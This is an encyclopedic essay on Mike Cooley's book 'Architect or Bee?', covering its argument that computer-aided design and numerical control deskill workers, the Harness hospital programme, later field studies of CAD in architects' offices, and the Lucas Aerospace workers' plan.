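# Mike Cooley's "Architect or Bee?": Computers, Skill and Who Designs the Work

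## The book, its argument from Marx, and its editions

*Architect or Bee?* is a short book on computers and work by the engineer and trade unionist Mike Cooley. It was published in Britain in 1980 with the subtitle *The Human/Technology Relationship*. Cooley argued that industry was introducing computers in a way that took planning and judgement away from skilled workers. Machinists had felt this first, and in Cooley's view it was now reaching draughtsmen, engineers and architects. He also held that engineers could design computer systems to build on their users' skills. The title comes from a passage in Karl Marx's *Capital* that compares an architect with a bee.

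Cooley (1934–2020) was writing about his own trade and had a stake in its future. He came from Tuam in County Galway. According to The Irish Times' *Mike Cooley obituary*, he served an apprenticeship in the town's sugar factory, studied mechanical engineering in Bremen and joined Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft parts, as a design engineer in 1962. Parkin, a fellow trade unionist, recalls in *Obituary* that Cooley kept his engineering job while serving as an elected president of the draughtsmen's union DATA. He was also a leading figure behind the Lucas Plan, a 1976 proposal by Lucas shop stewards to save jobs by making socially useful products. Lucas sacked him in 1980, the year of the book. According to Right Livelihood's *Mike Cooley*, the company complained that he spent too much time on union business or on the concerns of society as a whole. He went on to direct technology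 at the Greater London Enterprise Board, a job-creation agency, and to chair the board of the journal *AI & Society*.

Two technologies matter most to Cooley's case. Computer-aided design (CAD) is software for drawing, calculating and altering designs on a screen instead of a drawing board. Numerical control (NC) runs a machine tool, such as a lathe, from a coded program instead of by the operator's hands. He argued that both caused deskilling, the loss of skill from a job, or from the person doing it, when a machine or a new division of labour takes over the judgement the job requires.

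### Marx's architect and Cooley's

The passage is in chapter 7 of the first volume of *Capital*, where Marx describes what people do when they work. Marx grants that a spider's work resembles a weaver's and that a honeycomb would put many architects to shame. But even a bad architect, unlike the best bee, "raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality." This wording is from the standard English translation, which Hill prints at the head of a review of the book. For Marx, the worker already has the result in mind when the work begins.

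Marx is comparing people with animals here, and Archinect's *Architecture after capitalism in a world without work* reads the passage that way. He is not ranking occupations, because the weaver and anyone else who works with a purpose in mind belong in the same group as the architect.

Cooley starts from the same contrast but also applies the bee to people. In *Human Centred Systems* (1987), a ten-page paper that covers much of the book's ground, he writes that imagination separates people from other animals. A few lines later, he writes that HARNESS, a software package that confined architects to arranging ready-made building elements, reduced them to "bee-like behaviour". In the book, he uses the same phrase about whole societies. Hudson, in a blog post also called *Architect or Bee?*, quotes the book's description of two futures. In one, people react to systems and equipment that others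 have specified for them, while in the other, masses of people who know their own technical and political strength become the architects of a new kind of technology.

Cooley turns Marx's distinction between species into one between two kinds of human job. Marx's claim holds for human work as such, so no machine could make it false, but Cooley's holds for some jobs and not others, by degrees, and he could be wrong about any of them. Testing his claim means looking at a particular job before and after the computer arrives and seeing who decides what. A worker in a bee-like job still has the human capacity Marx described. An architect who spends the day placing standard elements, for example, can still imagine a building, though the job does not require it.

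Cooley had had the comparison in mind for some time. The notes to Cooley (1976), *Contradictions of Science and Technology in the Productive Process*, open with a reference to the same page of *Capital* that he later cited for the bee. His wording of the passage differs slightly from the standard translation, though the sense is the same. The translation places the finished result in the labourer's "imagination", while the 1987 paper and the bookseller's notice for the current edition of *Architect or Bee?* have "consciousness".

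### From the workshop to the design office

The argument takes from Marx the premise that people plan their work in their minds before they do it. Early in the twentieth century, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor set out to separate the planning from the doing. Under his method, which he called scientific management and others call Taylorism, managers time and study each job in isolation, take over all the mental work, including the planning, and tell each worker exactly what to do and how. In the 1987 paper, Cooley quotes Taylor as saying that the workman is "told minutely just what he is to do" and that any improvement he makes on his instructions is "fatal to success".

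These quotations are good evidence of what Taylor wanted, but weaker evidence of what happened in workshops. About the workshops, Cooley mostly just asserts that seventy years of scientific management had broken up one manual craft after another, including toolmaking, one of the most satisfying. He adds that planning moved from the shop floor to the offices, where it at first made the work more intellectual. Laboratories and design offices became the place where someone could still follow a job from start to finish, and Cooley later thought it had been naive to believe that Taylorism would not reach them.

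Some of what a skilled worker knows cannot be transferred to an office. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in practice but cannot fully put into words, such as a turner's feel for a cut. In his *Acceptance speech* for the Right Livelihood Award in 1981, Cooley took the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and gave an example. He and his colleagues were building an experimental vehicle and needed a size for an axle. Instead of doing the usual long calculation, they asked a skilled worker, who said 35 millimetres. They made the axle that size and it worked. The story shows that experience can yield a usable answer without a formula, but not that the answer was the best one, since Cooley did not say what the calculation would have given. More important for his argument, managers who collect only what workers can write down will collect less than the workers know.

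Cooley's third step comes from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed computing machines and whom Cooley calls one of the founders of the computer industry. Well before Taylor, Babbage wrote that the division of labour saves time in mental operations as well as mechanical ones. Cooley emphasises this claim, which implies that the division of labour could be applied to the design office. He also traces the idea back beyond Adam Smith, with whom it is usually associated, through Henry Martyn's 1701 tract on the East India trade to Plato's *Republic*.

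Computers then extend the division to office work. In *Computerization Taylor's Latest Disguise*, published the same year as the book, Cooley (1980) calls the computer a "Trojan Horse for Taylorism" and says that industry is repeating in intellectual work the mistakes it made with manual work. The 1987 paper describes how this happens. As firms build science into production, scientists and designers become ordinary members of the workforce. The firm buys them expensive equipment and expects it to run continuously, so the machine begins to set the pace. Management can then split the work into routine tasks and fix a time for each. The designer ends up carrying out what somebody else has imagined, as the machinist did after Taylor.

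Cooley rejected the obvious reply to his argument, that the computer might take over only the drudgery and leave people free for the creative part. Before he wrote the book, Cooley (1975), in *Computer Aided Design*, had described this as a widespread belief which the salesmen of expensive equipment were careful to encourage. By 1987 he objected more pointedly that someone must first divide design into creative and non-creative parts, and that this division is already Taylorism, the same separation of hand and brain that skilled manual workers had been through. He also denied that design can be divided so neatly.

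That last claim is hard to reconcile with the one from Babbage. If design resists division, firms that divide it should get worse designs, which would give them a commercial reason to stop. Cooley expected them to continue, and the 1987 paper offers two explanations without fully separating them. The first is that engineers think good design reduces uncertainty, and they call a system scientific when it is predictable, repeatable and measurable. Human judgement is none of these, so a conscientious engineer designs it out. Cooley replies that people are good at handling uncertainty, so a system that includes them may be more robust. The second explanation is power. Cooley writes of a "relentless drive to control and exploit all who work", which architects had wrongly assumed would not affect them.

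The remedy depends on which of these is right. Better training for engineers might correct a mistaken idea of science, but it would do little about employers who want control and are prepared to accept lower quality to get it.

Cooley's own research was more guarded than his book about how far these changes had gone by 1980. In March 1981 he completed a doctorate at North East London Polytechnic on how CAD affects designers and designing. *About Professor Michael Cooley*, a page from SETU, the Irish university that houses a research laboratory in his name, quotes both the hypothesis and the result. He hypothesised that CAD would bring into design the technical and occupational problems already visible in skilled manual work. The findings "in total tended to support" this, with some of the problems of Taylorist organisation "beginning to be evident" in design. The book's two futures extrapolate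 this early trend to its end. Six years after the thesis, Cooley was still calling for research to establish whether the trouble lay in the very way industry introduced CAD or only in its misuse.

### Technology as something people make

Cooley wanted neither to accept computers as they were nor to refuse them, because he thought they did not have to deskill workers. He told an audience in 1981 that science and technology are not given in the way that the sun and the moon are. Technology "was made by people like us", he said, and people who find that it fails them have a right and a responsibility to change it. In a line that Hill quotes from the book, Cooley says there is still time to question "the linear drive forward of this technology".

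The 1987 paper gives the more theoretical version of the argument, which is that a society builds its assumptions into its machines, so technology can take more than one form, just as different cultures have different music, literature and languages. The analogy is imperfect, because a language can vary almost without limit, while any lathe has to cut metal to size. There is a choice where two designs would both do the job but would affect the person at the machine differently. Showing that such a choice exists takes a working example of the alternative design, and Cooley offered several, including another way of programming a lathe. He called these designs human-centred systems, meaning technology that uses and extends the skill of the person working with it.

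Cooley applied the same thinking to what factories make. Parkin quotes the book's introduction, where Cooley points out that control systems can guide a missile accurately to another continent, while blind and disabled people get around cities much as they did in medieval times. Engineers had the skill to help them, but their employers had directed it to other work. This argument leads readily to socially useful production, which means making goods chosen for the needs they meet and not only for the profit they bring.

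Cooley was a Marxist, but he did not think a change of owners would be enough. Hill reports that the book quotes Lenin in 1918 urging Russia to study and teach the Taylor system and adapt it to socialist ends. Cooley comments that socialism has to mean more freedom. He thinks workers constrained by Taylorism all day will not develop the confidence and range of abilities to take a creative part in running a society. On this view, the harm comes from how work is organised and from the equipment that enforces it, so it would continue after a revolution that changed neither. The 1980 article also calls the adoption of human-centred systems a question of "profound ideological and political significance".

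### The editions

The book has had four main English editions under two subtitles.

| Year | Publisher | Subtitle | Pages | Editor or introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Langley Technical Services, Slough | The Human/Technology Relationship | 104 | Shirley Cooley, compiler and editor |
| 1982 | South End Press, Boston | The Human/Technology Relationship | 134 | Introduction by David Noble |
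| 1987 | Hogarth Press, London | The Human Price of Technology | 193 | Introduction by Anthony Barnett |
| 2015 or 2016 | Spokesman Books, Nottingham | The Human Price of Technology | 200 | Introduction by Frances O'Grady |

Cooley's wife, Shirley, compiled and edited his *Architect or bee?* (1980), according to the library record. The compiling credit suggests that she worked at least partly from existing texts, which is plausible because Cooley had been publishing on CAD since a union booklet of 1972. The book belonged to a series called Hand and Brain and has about a hundred pages of text, followed by a four-page bibliography. The American edition, *Architect or Bee?* (1982), came out in March of that year with an introduction by Noble, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

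The edition Cooley revised for Hogarth, *Architect or bee?* (1987), has an introduction by Barnett and an index. At 193 pages it is nearly twice as long as the Slough edition, partly because its pages are smaller. In *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial for *AI & Society*, Gill (2016) connects the new subtitle with the far-reaching effect of technology on society, and quotes Barnett's summary of Cooley's outlook, that the future is not "out there" waiting to be discovered, as a coastline is. Cooley had used much the same image in the 1981 speech, with Columbus and America.

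Writers often wrongly give the 1980 book the 1987 subtitle, as Parkin does. Some listings for Cooley's *Architect or Bee?* (1987), including one that dates it to 25 June, name Chatto & Windus as the publisher, but it is the same book as Hogarth's, with the same ISBN. Cooley's *Architect or Bee?* (2015), the Spokesman edition with an introduction by O'Grady, then General Secretary of the Trades Union Congress, is usually dated 2016, though booksellers give 11 December 2015.

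Sources differ on how many languages the book has been translated into, with counts from six to more than twenty. Right Livelihood gives the higher figure for Cooley's writings as a whole, and other sources may have mistakenly applied it to this book.

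## Computer-aided design: the architect with a fixed set of parts

Cooley's main example of a computer making an architect's job bee-like is HARNESS. The 1987 paper describes it as software that treated every building as a communication route, in effect a corridor with rooms attached. The computer stored a number of ready-made elements, and the architect could use only these, arranging them around the route on a screen to produce different buildings. Cooley compares this to working with a sophisticated Lego set, because the architect chooses where the pieces go but not what they are.

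Cooley's evidence that this did lasting harm comes from a British Computer Society meeting, where architects from a local authority described what had happened to colleagues who spent two or three years on such systems. They said these colleagues struggled to find normal design work afterwards because employers regarded them as deskilled. The account is second-hand, and it is evidence that employers' opinions hurt these architects' job prospects, but not that the architects had lost their skills.

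### The hospitals called Harness

Cooley does not say in the paper who made HARNESS or what buildings it was for. It was very probably part of the British hospital programme of the same name, which closely fits his description. Fair's *Modernization of our Hospital System* (2018) covers the history of that programme, using the health ministry's papers.

In 1962 the government promised ninety new hospitals in England and Wales by 1975, and the ministry looked for ways to design them faster. By 1969 its architects planned to standardise whole hospital departments and join them to a corridor that carried the services. They called the corridor the "Harness zone", after the wiring harness in a car. Ceri Davies, a senior member of the team, proposed fitting every department into a strip about fifteen metres wide, so that any department could join any other. Davies described the result as a "standard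 kit of parts" for an almost endless range of hospitals. A minister told the Commons in November 1970 that the departments would come in a range of sizes to suit different needs and sites (Hansard, 1970).

An undated hospital-planning document, *Development Control Plan Sub System*, describes the Harness programme as "already exploring" CAD techniques. Fair writes that programs developed with help from Cambridge University could generate workable layouts within days. If the computer was proposing layouts, it was also taking over some of the arranging, the one decision Cooley thought the architect still had.

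The standard parts were older than the programs, however. William Tatton-Brown, the ministry's chief architect, had earlier worked on Hertfordshire's standardised steel-framed schools, which the county began building in the 1940s. In February 1966 the Minister of Health told Parliament that all hospital design and a number of mass-produced components already followed standard dimensions (Hansard, 1966). An architect designing a Harness hospital by hand would still have had a fixed set of large parts to work with. The restriction came from the ministry's decision to standardise, which the computer made easier to carry out.

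Architects have also long chosen doors and windows from catalogues, and nobody thinks this deskills them, so Cooley must be objecting to more than the use of standard parts. One difference is that a standard ward settles how a large piece of the hospital will work, while a standard door leaves almost the whole building still to design. Another is whether the architect can add to the stock. Cooley's architect was confined to somebody else's library. Trushell (1988), in *The Effects of Computer Aided Draughting on Architectural Practice*, a thesis at Glasgow University, describes an Edinburgh practice that was using a different system, RUCAPS, to draw a large hospital. RUCAPS also assembled drawings from stored components, about 4,500 of them, but the practice's own architects had defined them and could add more, including by stretching an old component to make a new one.

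Cooley's complaint therefore holds for closed systems with large parts. Under Harness, the architects in the ministry and the regional hospital boards had the demanding work of designing the standard departments, and whoever later put the departments together would have had a much less demanding job. This is close to Taylor's separation of planning from doing, except that the division is within one profession.

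The programme also had a problem that supports Cooley's argument. A standard department has to assume a particular way of running a hospital, but the regional boards ran theirs differently. When a group of nurses looked at one proposed department, they found that its preparation area allowed only one method of supplying sterile equipment, which many hospitals could not afford or did not want. Fixing this would have meant redesigning the room, which an architect who could only decide where the department went could not do.

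The ministry gave up the full system in 1975 because of its cost and tensions with the regional boards. Only two complete Harness hospitals were built, at Dudley and Stafford. A simpler successor called Nucleus, which standardised the planning but not the structure or cladding, had more than fifty schemes under way by 1986. The Harness programme had ended five years before Cooley's book came out, and few architects can have worked on it for long. The architects in the British Computer Society story had probably been using a different system, since local authorities designed schools and housing and left hospitals to the regional boards.

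### Separating the dull work from the creative work

CAD's defenders promised that it would take over only the drudgery. Cooley began his 1987 reply by contrasting people with machines. He described people as slow, inconsistent and unreliable but highly creative, and machines as fast, consistent and reliable but "totally non-creative". Some early writers on computing had thought that these qualities complemented each other, and hoped for a partnership in which each did what it was good at.

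Cooley accepts the contrast but denies that such a partnership follows from it, because the two sorts of work depend on each other at every step. Designers collect quantitative information, review it and make a judgement, which changes what information they need next. The proportion of quantitative to creative work depends on what they are designing. Cooley writes that even if someone could define the non-creative portion, nobody could readily say at what stage the creative element has to come in. Suppose an architect calculates the depth of a beam, finds that it would spoil the ceiling of the room below, and decides to move a wall. Nobody could have scheduled that decision, and an architect who received only the finished calculation might not have made it.

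Cooley cites only his own book for the claim that machines are totally non-creative. The argument about timing does not depend on that claim. Even if a machine could come up with good design ideas, as later AI systems have given people reason to think, nobody could say beforehand when a designer's judgement will matter. But a creative machine would ruin the promise Cooley was attacking, because people could no longer count on being left the creative work.

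Architects who used CAD did divide the work, though not in the way its defenders had in mind. For *The Coming of CAD and the Changing Culture of the Architect's Practice*, O'Connell and Spencer (1991) interviewed 27 architects at three British practices that all used the GABLE system. Few felt they were designing with it yet. They sketched a building until they had more or less settled it, then put it on the computer. One said that CAD began "when you put down the 6B pencil and pick up the 2H", meaning when an architect changes from a soft pencil for sketching to a hard one for exact lines.

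This left judgement to the architects, but the computer still affected when they had to use it. Twenty of the 27 said they had to specify things earlier than they would have at a drawing board. A bank's architect who used to "jump in with both feet" and work out the building while drawing it now had to understand it much better before starting. That is good evidence for Cooley's point about timing, but the laboratory studies that O'Connell and Spencer review are mixed. Whitefield (1986) found that CAD relieved designers of mundane work but then constrained them with new demands. Waern (1986), however, found that people at a drawing board planned more before they began, and that CAD users worried less about early accuracy because they could correct mistakes later. In a more recent review, Tufail reports that Robertson and Radcliffe (2009) found that using CAD in the first stages harmed creative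 work because designers fixed on a solution too soon. The architects who kept sketching may have been avoiding this.

### The igniter

Cooley also worried that designers working on a screen would stop recognising the things they were designing. His example in the 1981 speech is an igniter, a part like a spark plug, for the afterburner of a jet engine. The designer belonged to the first generation that had never worked with physical objects, knew the part only as coordinates, and put the decimal point one place too far to the right. Deskilled workers on the shop floor hunted for material ten times bigger in every direction, made the igniter and crashed it down on the designer's desk. The designer did not see anything wrong with it.

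Making something ten times bigger in every direction gives it a thousand times the volume, yet several people who should have caught the mistake missed it. Cooley gives no firm, date or name, and the story may have been exaggerated in retelling. Designers could misplace a decimal point on paper too. The story is relevant to computers because nobody noticed that the size was wrong, so both the designer and the machinists must have lost the experience needed to see it.

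Trushell's findings in Edinburgh were milder. RUCAPS could not detect errors of dimension, so an operator could draw walls that failed to meet, or put a door and a column in the same place. Such errors were immediately obvious in manual drawing, according to Trushell. But RUCAPS produced all the drawings of a building from one stored model, so they agreed with each other, which removed a common source of trouble on building sites.

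### How fast, and how tiring?

Cooley also saw the machine's speed as a problem, because designers had to keep up with it. He gave figures for this twice, and they differ.

| | 1981 speech | 1987 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the designer's decision rate | 1,800% | "approximately 1900", with no unit |
| Fall in the first hour | Creativity, 30% | Design efficiency, 30–40% |
| Fall in the second hour | Creativity, 80% | Design efficiency, 70–80% |

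The two decision rates may be the same measurement, since a rate that rises by 1,800% reaches 1,900% of the original, or nineteen times as high. Either way, the figure describes extreme cases. Cooley says the AUEW, the engineering union that had published his 1972 booklet on CAD, found "instances" of it in certain types of mechanical design. He cites no report and does not explain what the union counted as a decision. The definition matters because someone accepting or rejecting options on a screen makes many small decisions quickly, and nineteen of those may be less work than one hard decision at a drawing board.

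Cooley attributes the hourly figures to experiments and cites A. Bernholz in the proceedings of a 1973 conference on CAD in Eindhoven, without a title or page number. He does not say how many engineers took part, what they were designing or how anyone measured their efficiency. He also does not make clear whether the fall in the second hour is from the original level or from what remained after the first. If it is from what remained, the engineers ended up at between 12% and 21% of their normal efficiency. The speech uses the lowest figure for the first hour and the highest for the second, which makes the decline look steeper, and describes it as a decline in creativity rather than efficiency. An engineer can slow down without having worse ideas, so evidence about efficiency does not establish a loss of creativity.

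Trushell's two practices offer a rough check on the size of the effect. The Edinburgh office divided computer time into two-hour sessions to limit stress. Its more experienced operators learned to do double sessions, and some thought four hours at a stretch more productive than two separate sessions. They could hardly have thought so if they had lost three-quarters of their efficiency by the end of the second hour. A Glasgow firm cut its sessions from three hours to two and a half and saw no drop in output. People did get tired, and one Glasgow operator was too worn out to drive home after seven hours at the screen. Trushell reports that most operators became noticeably less efficient over long sessions, but he had no measurements of performance. These offices were mostly producing drawings, while Bernholz's engineers were apparently designing, so their experience does not refute the 1973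 figures, but it is a good reason not to apply them to CAD in general.

### Fourteen predictions in two Scottish offices

Trushell mainly wanted to see how CAD affected architects' offices, and one of his tests was a list of Cooley's. Cooley had set out fourteen "indicators" that would follow when an office installed a draughting system, and Trushell took him to mean that they were inevitable. In Edinburgh, the architects Reiach and Hall had shared a RUCAPS system with a firm of engineers since 1979. In Glasgow, the practice Baxter Clark and Paul had set up a separate firm, Computer Graphic Design, to run a GDS system, which it installed in 1982. Trushell confirmed seven of the indicators, rejected five and found mixed evidence on the other two.

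| Verdict | Cooley's indicators |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Shift work or overtime to suit the machine; systems centred on the machine; quantitative decisions overriding the designer's judgement (to a limited extent); fragmented skills; faster work; more stress; knowledge going out of date |
| Denied | Alienation from the work; design losing touch with the real world; deskilling of design (largely denied); job insecurity, particularly for older men; designers becoming proletarian, with more union membership and militancy |
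| Mixed | Standard routines limiting creativity; loss of control over the work environment |

Most of the confirmed indicators concern the machine's direct effect on its user. Stress was the clearest, and Trushell says he "emphatically confirmed" it. The architects in Edinburgh worked alone in a basement, crammed as much as they could into each session, and put up with a noisy plotter and a loud bleep whenever they made a mistake. Some of this had little to do with CAD. Trushell points out that moving the plotter to another room would have dealt with the noise, and the Glasgow firm had a well-designed computer room where colleagues sat close together. The finding of faster work also depends mainly on Edinburgh, where architects felt they had to respond at once to the system's prompts. The Glasgow operators took similar prompts as a sign of how efficiently they were working.

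Trushell's denial that the architects were deskilled matters most for the book, but it is a narrow claim. He attributes it to the architects doing almost all their design work away from the computer, so they kept their skill at design even as they lost their skill at manual draughting. When they did some designing on the machine, its speed left them less time to think, and some of the work suffered. The finding shows that an office can use CAD without deskilling its designers, provided they continue to design elsewhere. We can infer little from it about a system like HARNESS, where architects design on the screen.

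Trushell found no sign that designers feared for their jobs, and neither practice had made anyone redundant directly because of the computer. But both needed fewer people for the same work. Baxter Clark and Paul had hired nobody since the computer arrived and had not replaced people who left, and staff at the Glasgow firm agreed that there would be wholesale redundancies if the whole profession adopted CAD. Trushell's finding on job insecurity is not much of a test, because he was talking to people who still had jobs. Nor is his denial of union militancy, because, as he says, architects were not unionised.

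The findings on creativity were mixed because the programs differed. RUCAPS could not draw skewed grids and made its curves out of short straight lines, and architects in Edinburgh feared that designers would drop good ideas because the computer handled them badly. GDS drew circles and awkward angles easily, and its users felt freer than they had with a pencil. These cases illustrate Cooley's point about fixed parts better than HARNESS does, because nobody had decided to restrict these architects. The limits came with a program bought for other reasons, and a different program removed them.

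Trushell's evidence is thin for such firm verdicts. In Edinburgh, he held two long joint interviews with a partner and an associate, and seven shorter ones with staff, three of whom did not use the computer. He also drew on some internal papers and informal conversation. He had worked with the firm for three years. He showed drafts to the people he had interviewed, and when some objected to his wording, he changed "crisis" and "awkward" to "demands" and "complex". If this biased the results, it probably made the offices look happier than they were.

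### What the firm wants from the computer

Following the management researchers Buchanan and Boddy, Trushell held that an organisation's structure depends on how managers use technology, not on the technology itself. O'Connell and Spencer provide better evidence for this, because the three practices they studied had the same software, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Architects at a commercial practice under financial pressure said that the main effect was quicker turnround, with fewer people doing more work. Those in a city council's housing department said they could try out more options, and they brought tenants in to experiment with colour schemes on the screen. A bank's in-house architects regarded the system as a useful but low-level tool. The three groups also did different kinds of work, so the outlook of each firm may not explain all of the difference.

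Cooley forecast in 1977 that CAD would fragment jobs and deskill design. O'Connell and Spencer did not measure fragmentation. Very few of the architects they studied thought CAD was deskilling the design process, though some regretted the end of individual drawing styles. Students were more worried. At Sheffield, 17 of 27 second-year architecture students learning GABLE from its developers were concerned about a loss of individuality in design.

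A 2022 experiment separated some of the effects that Cooley had treated as one. According to Aalto University's *Designers find better solutions with computer assistance but sacrifice creative touch*, designers who worked with a program that searched for good solutions produced better and more varied designs than those without it, and found the task less demanding. But they also felt less agency and less ownership of the result.

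## Machine tools and the Lucas Plan: Cooley's alternatives

The human-centred system Cooley explained most fully was a lathe. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. On an ordinary lathe, the turner decides the order and depth of the cuts and how fast to move the tool, and adjusts these while working. With numerical control (NC), somebody has to make these decisions beforehand and put them in a program.

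In the 1987 paper, Cooley describes the usual method, symbolic part programming. A programmer decides how to machine the part, defines its points, lines and surfaces, and writes commands that move the tool along them, using the limited vocabulary of a programming language. A computer turns the commands into a tape that runs the lathe. Cooley thought this was an attempt to build into the machine the intelligence a skilled worker would have used on the job. When the programmer works in an office, the lathe operator has little to do but load the metal and watch for trouble.

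Mathematicians once wrote machine tools' instructions in numbers. Time's *How to Talk to a Tool*, written when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had just developed a programming language for the machines, describes the language as "English-like" and within the reach of any good machinist. A firm could therefore have trained its turners to program, so giving the work to office staff was a choice about jobs as well as machines.

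In 1981 Cooley said that he and his colleagues had examined advanced NC equipment and found it "incredibly de-skilling". He gave no details but cited a report in the trade magazine *American Machinist*, which he said gave the ideal operator a mental age of twelve. The 1987 paper dates the report to July 1979, without an article title, author or page, and says only that someone "mentioned" the figure. The report may have recommended such workers or just quoted an employer. The remark shows at most how somebody in the trade regarded NC operators, not how much skill their job required.

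### Programming by doing

As an alternative, Cooley recommended analogic part programming, which David Gossard had developed in a 1975 doctoral thesis at MIT. A screen shows the machine's working area, including the workpiece, the fixtures that hold it and the cutting tool. The turner moves the tool on the screen with a crank or joystick, while a readout gives its position precisely enough for machining. The system records these movements as the program, and the lathe repeats them to cut the metal. The turner needs no programming language and can plan the cut much as they would at an ordinary lathe.

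However, a screen cannot reproduce everything a turner goes by, because part of the feel for a cut comes from sound and vibration. The lathe Cooley described in 1981 dealt with some of this by having the worker judge the rigidity of the system, meaning how far the metal, the tool and the machine would give under the force of cutting. He said that he and his colleagues had studied a turner's work on a conventional lathe and found 180 "sub-sets" of intelligence in it, which they could combine in a new set of controls. Taylor also began by breaking a skilled job into small parts. Cooley wanted to leave the judgement with the turner, but a company could have used the same analysis to remove it.

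Large companies and funding bodies showed no enthusiasm for analogic programming. Cooley attributed this to "an entirely political judgement rather than a technological one", but he offered no evidence from any firm that had turned it down, and there were technical reasons to hesitate. A joystick suits a part that a turner could have cut by hand, but not a curved surface that somebody has to calculate. If a customer changes one dimension, a programmer may need to alter only a line or two of a symbolic program, while a turner might have to record the cut again. These drawbacks matter least to a workshop making small batches of simple parts, so refusals from such workshops would be the best evidence for Cooley's view.

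The method would not have protected turners by itself either, because an employer could have paid one skilled turner to record programs for ten lathes and hired unskilled people to run them.

### Rosenbrock's displays

Cooley's example from office work was a program by Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester. Control engineers design the systems that, for instance, hold an engine at a steady speed when its load changes. Rosenbrock's software drew diagrams of how a proposed system would behave. The engineer could judge from these whether the system was stable, how quickly it responded and how badly disturbances would upset it. If the result was not good enough, the engineer used the diagrams to decide what to change, made the change and looked again.

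Rosenbrock contrasted this with what he called the "automated manual", software that would codify what experienced designers know and reduce the job to simple choices that someone with less training could make. He thought engineers who built such systems were showing "a loss of nerve, a loss of belief in human abilities".

Rosenbrock reasoned that computers are good at calculation and people are good at recognising patterns and sizing up complicated situations. Cooley reports this with approval, even though it resembles the partnership between people and machines that he criticises earlier in the same paper. The difference is that Rosenbrock's engineers decided for themselves when to stop calculating and make a judgement, so nobody had to divide design into creative and non-creative parts beforehand. The software is a good answer to Cooley's complaint that a designer's judgement cannot be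 scheduled. But it was no use to an employer who wanted cheaper staff, because only a trained engineer could read the diagrams.

### A human-centred factory

The largest attempt to build what Cooley had in mind was a project under ESPRIT, the European Community's information technology research programme. The project dealt with computer-integrated manufacturing, in which linked computers handle a product from design to machining. Cooley wrote that nine partners in three countries were to build the world's first human-centred system of this kind, with £3.8 million from the Community over three years. He promised that the worker would "dominate the machine rather than the other way round". Danish teams would work on the design software, German teams on planning and British teams on manufacturing. Cooley's employer, the Greater London Enterprise Board, coordinated the project.

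The partners did deliver a prototype. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, it ran on personal computers linked across a factory and was meant for firms making small and medium batches. The partners used existing software wherever they could. They demonstrated a group of computer-controlled lathes at Rolls-Royce's Leavesden plant, scheduling software at the University of Bremen, and a small unit making electrical connectors near Portsmouth. The design group produced a program that let people sketch by hand, discuss the sketch and send the finished version to a CAD system. This would have suited the architects who preferred to settle a building on paper first.

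These demonstrations show that engineers could build such equipment and put it into working factories. According to the Commission's summary, the partners also identified areas where using human skill could be more effective than conventional automation. The summary gives no figures for output, quality or cost, and does not record whether turners at Leavesden programmed their lathes on a screen as Gossard had proposed. Six of the organisations involved expected to sell products or services based on the work during 1990. According to the summary, a company installing such a system for the first time would need significant changes in its organisation, culture, training and finance, which would have been a serious obstacle for a firm that only wanted a new lathe.

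### From the occupation to the plan

Lucas Aerospace workers had been asking since the early 1970s what their factories should make, as well as how. The company had grown by taking over smaller firms, and its workers expected it to close some plants. Cooley puts the workforce at 18,000 in 17 plants. Elliott (1977), in *The Lucas Aerospace workers' campaign*, gives the same total for 1970 and says it had fallen to around 13,000 by 1974. Elliott, a lecturer at the Open University, was a voluntary technical adviser to the shop stewards. The workers belonged to thirteen unions, so stewards from all the sites formed a "combine" committee to act together.

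In 1972, while they were still organising it, the company announced it would close a London plant employing about 1,500 people. By Cooley's account, the workers occupied the plant and stopped the company moving equipment in or out. They could not see where the occupation was leading, and by the sixth weekend morale was so low that they left the building empty. The company sent in a demolition crew, which tore off the roof, took out the expensive equipment and set fire to the rest. Cooley thought they had gone wrong by campaigning only to make "the same old products in the same old way". In the discussions afterwards, one worker asked why they could not use their skills to make things the community needed.

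In his speech, Cooley traces the plan to that question. According to the plan's introduction, which Elliott quotes, the idea arose at a meeting in November 1974 with Tony Benn, the Labour industry minister. Benn warned the stewards of possible cuts in aerospace and military work and advised them to consider other products. Both accounts could be true, since a worker could have raised the question two years before anyone thought of writing a corporate plan. But by leaving Benn out, Cooley makes the plan sound more independent of government than it was, since the stewards hoped ministers would help pay for it.

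The shop stewards' committee first asked outsiders for ideas. Cooley says they wrote to 180 experts, including professors, professional bodies and trade union leaders, and received three useful replies. Elliott also reports three, but from 150 letters to people and organisations in the environmental and alternative technology movements. The committee then sent a questionnaire to its own members. According to Cooley, a sociologist advised the stewards to avoid changing respondents' minds, and they deliberately did the opposite. They asked workers to think of themselves as consumers as well as producers. Workers could also answer by building a model or talking.

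Cooley describes an "incredible outpouring of creativity" within six weeks, which produced 150 proposals that the stewards wrote up in six volumes. Elliott also gives the number of proposals as 150, but he counts five documents of 200 pages each and says the stewards spent several months discussing and drafting the plan before presenting it to the press in January 1976. By his account, they also sent technical reviews to each site to stimulate ideas, and the sites set up project teams, so the workers' suggestions came out of considerable preparation.

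The plan also proposed organising the work in teams, where shop-floor workers would contribute their experience and technical staff their scientific knowledge, on more equal terms than before. Some of the products the stewards proposed also applied Cooley's ideas about skill. Remote-controlled equipment for repairing oil rigs underwater, fighting fires and mining would keep workers out of danger but still use their skills.

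### A bus on rails, a child's cart and a heat pump

The road-rail vehicle was a bus that could also run on railway lines. Cooley said rubber tyres would let it climb a slope of one in six, far steeper than an ordinary train can manage, so a new line could follow the land instead of needing cuttings and embankments. Canadian engineers had already fitted guide wheels to a car, but the driver would have had to take them off to return to the road. One of Cooley's colleagues suggested a small wheel that followed the track and could be lifted out of the way. This was the vehicle whose axle a skilled worker had sized by experience.

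After testing a small prototype, workers collected money in the factories and bought an old coach. They rebuilt it at North East London Polytechnic and ran it successfully on a railway line in Sussex. The run showed that the mechanism worked, but gave little evidence about maintenance, safety in regular service or how many the company could sell. By 1981 Cooley was calling the coach "technological agit-prop", and it was being used to lead demonstrations against unemployment.

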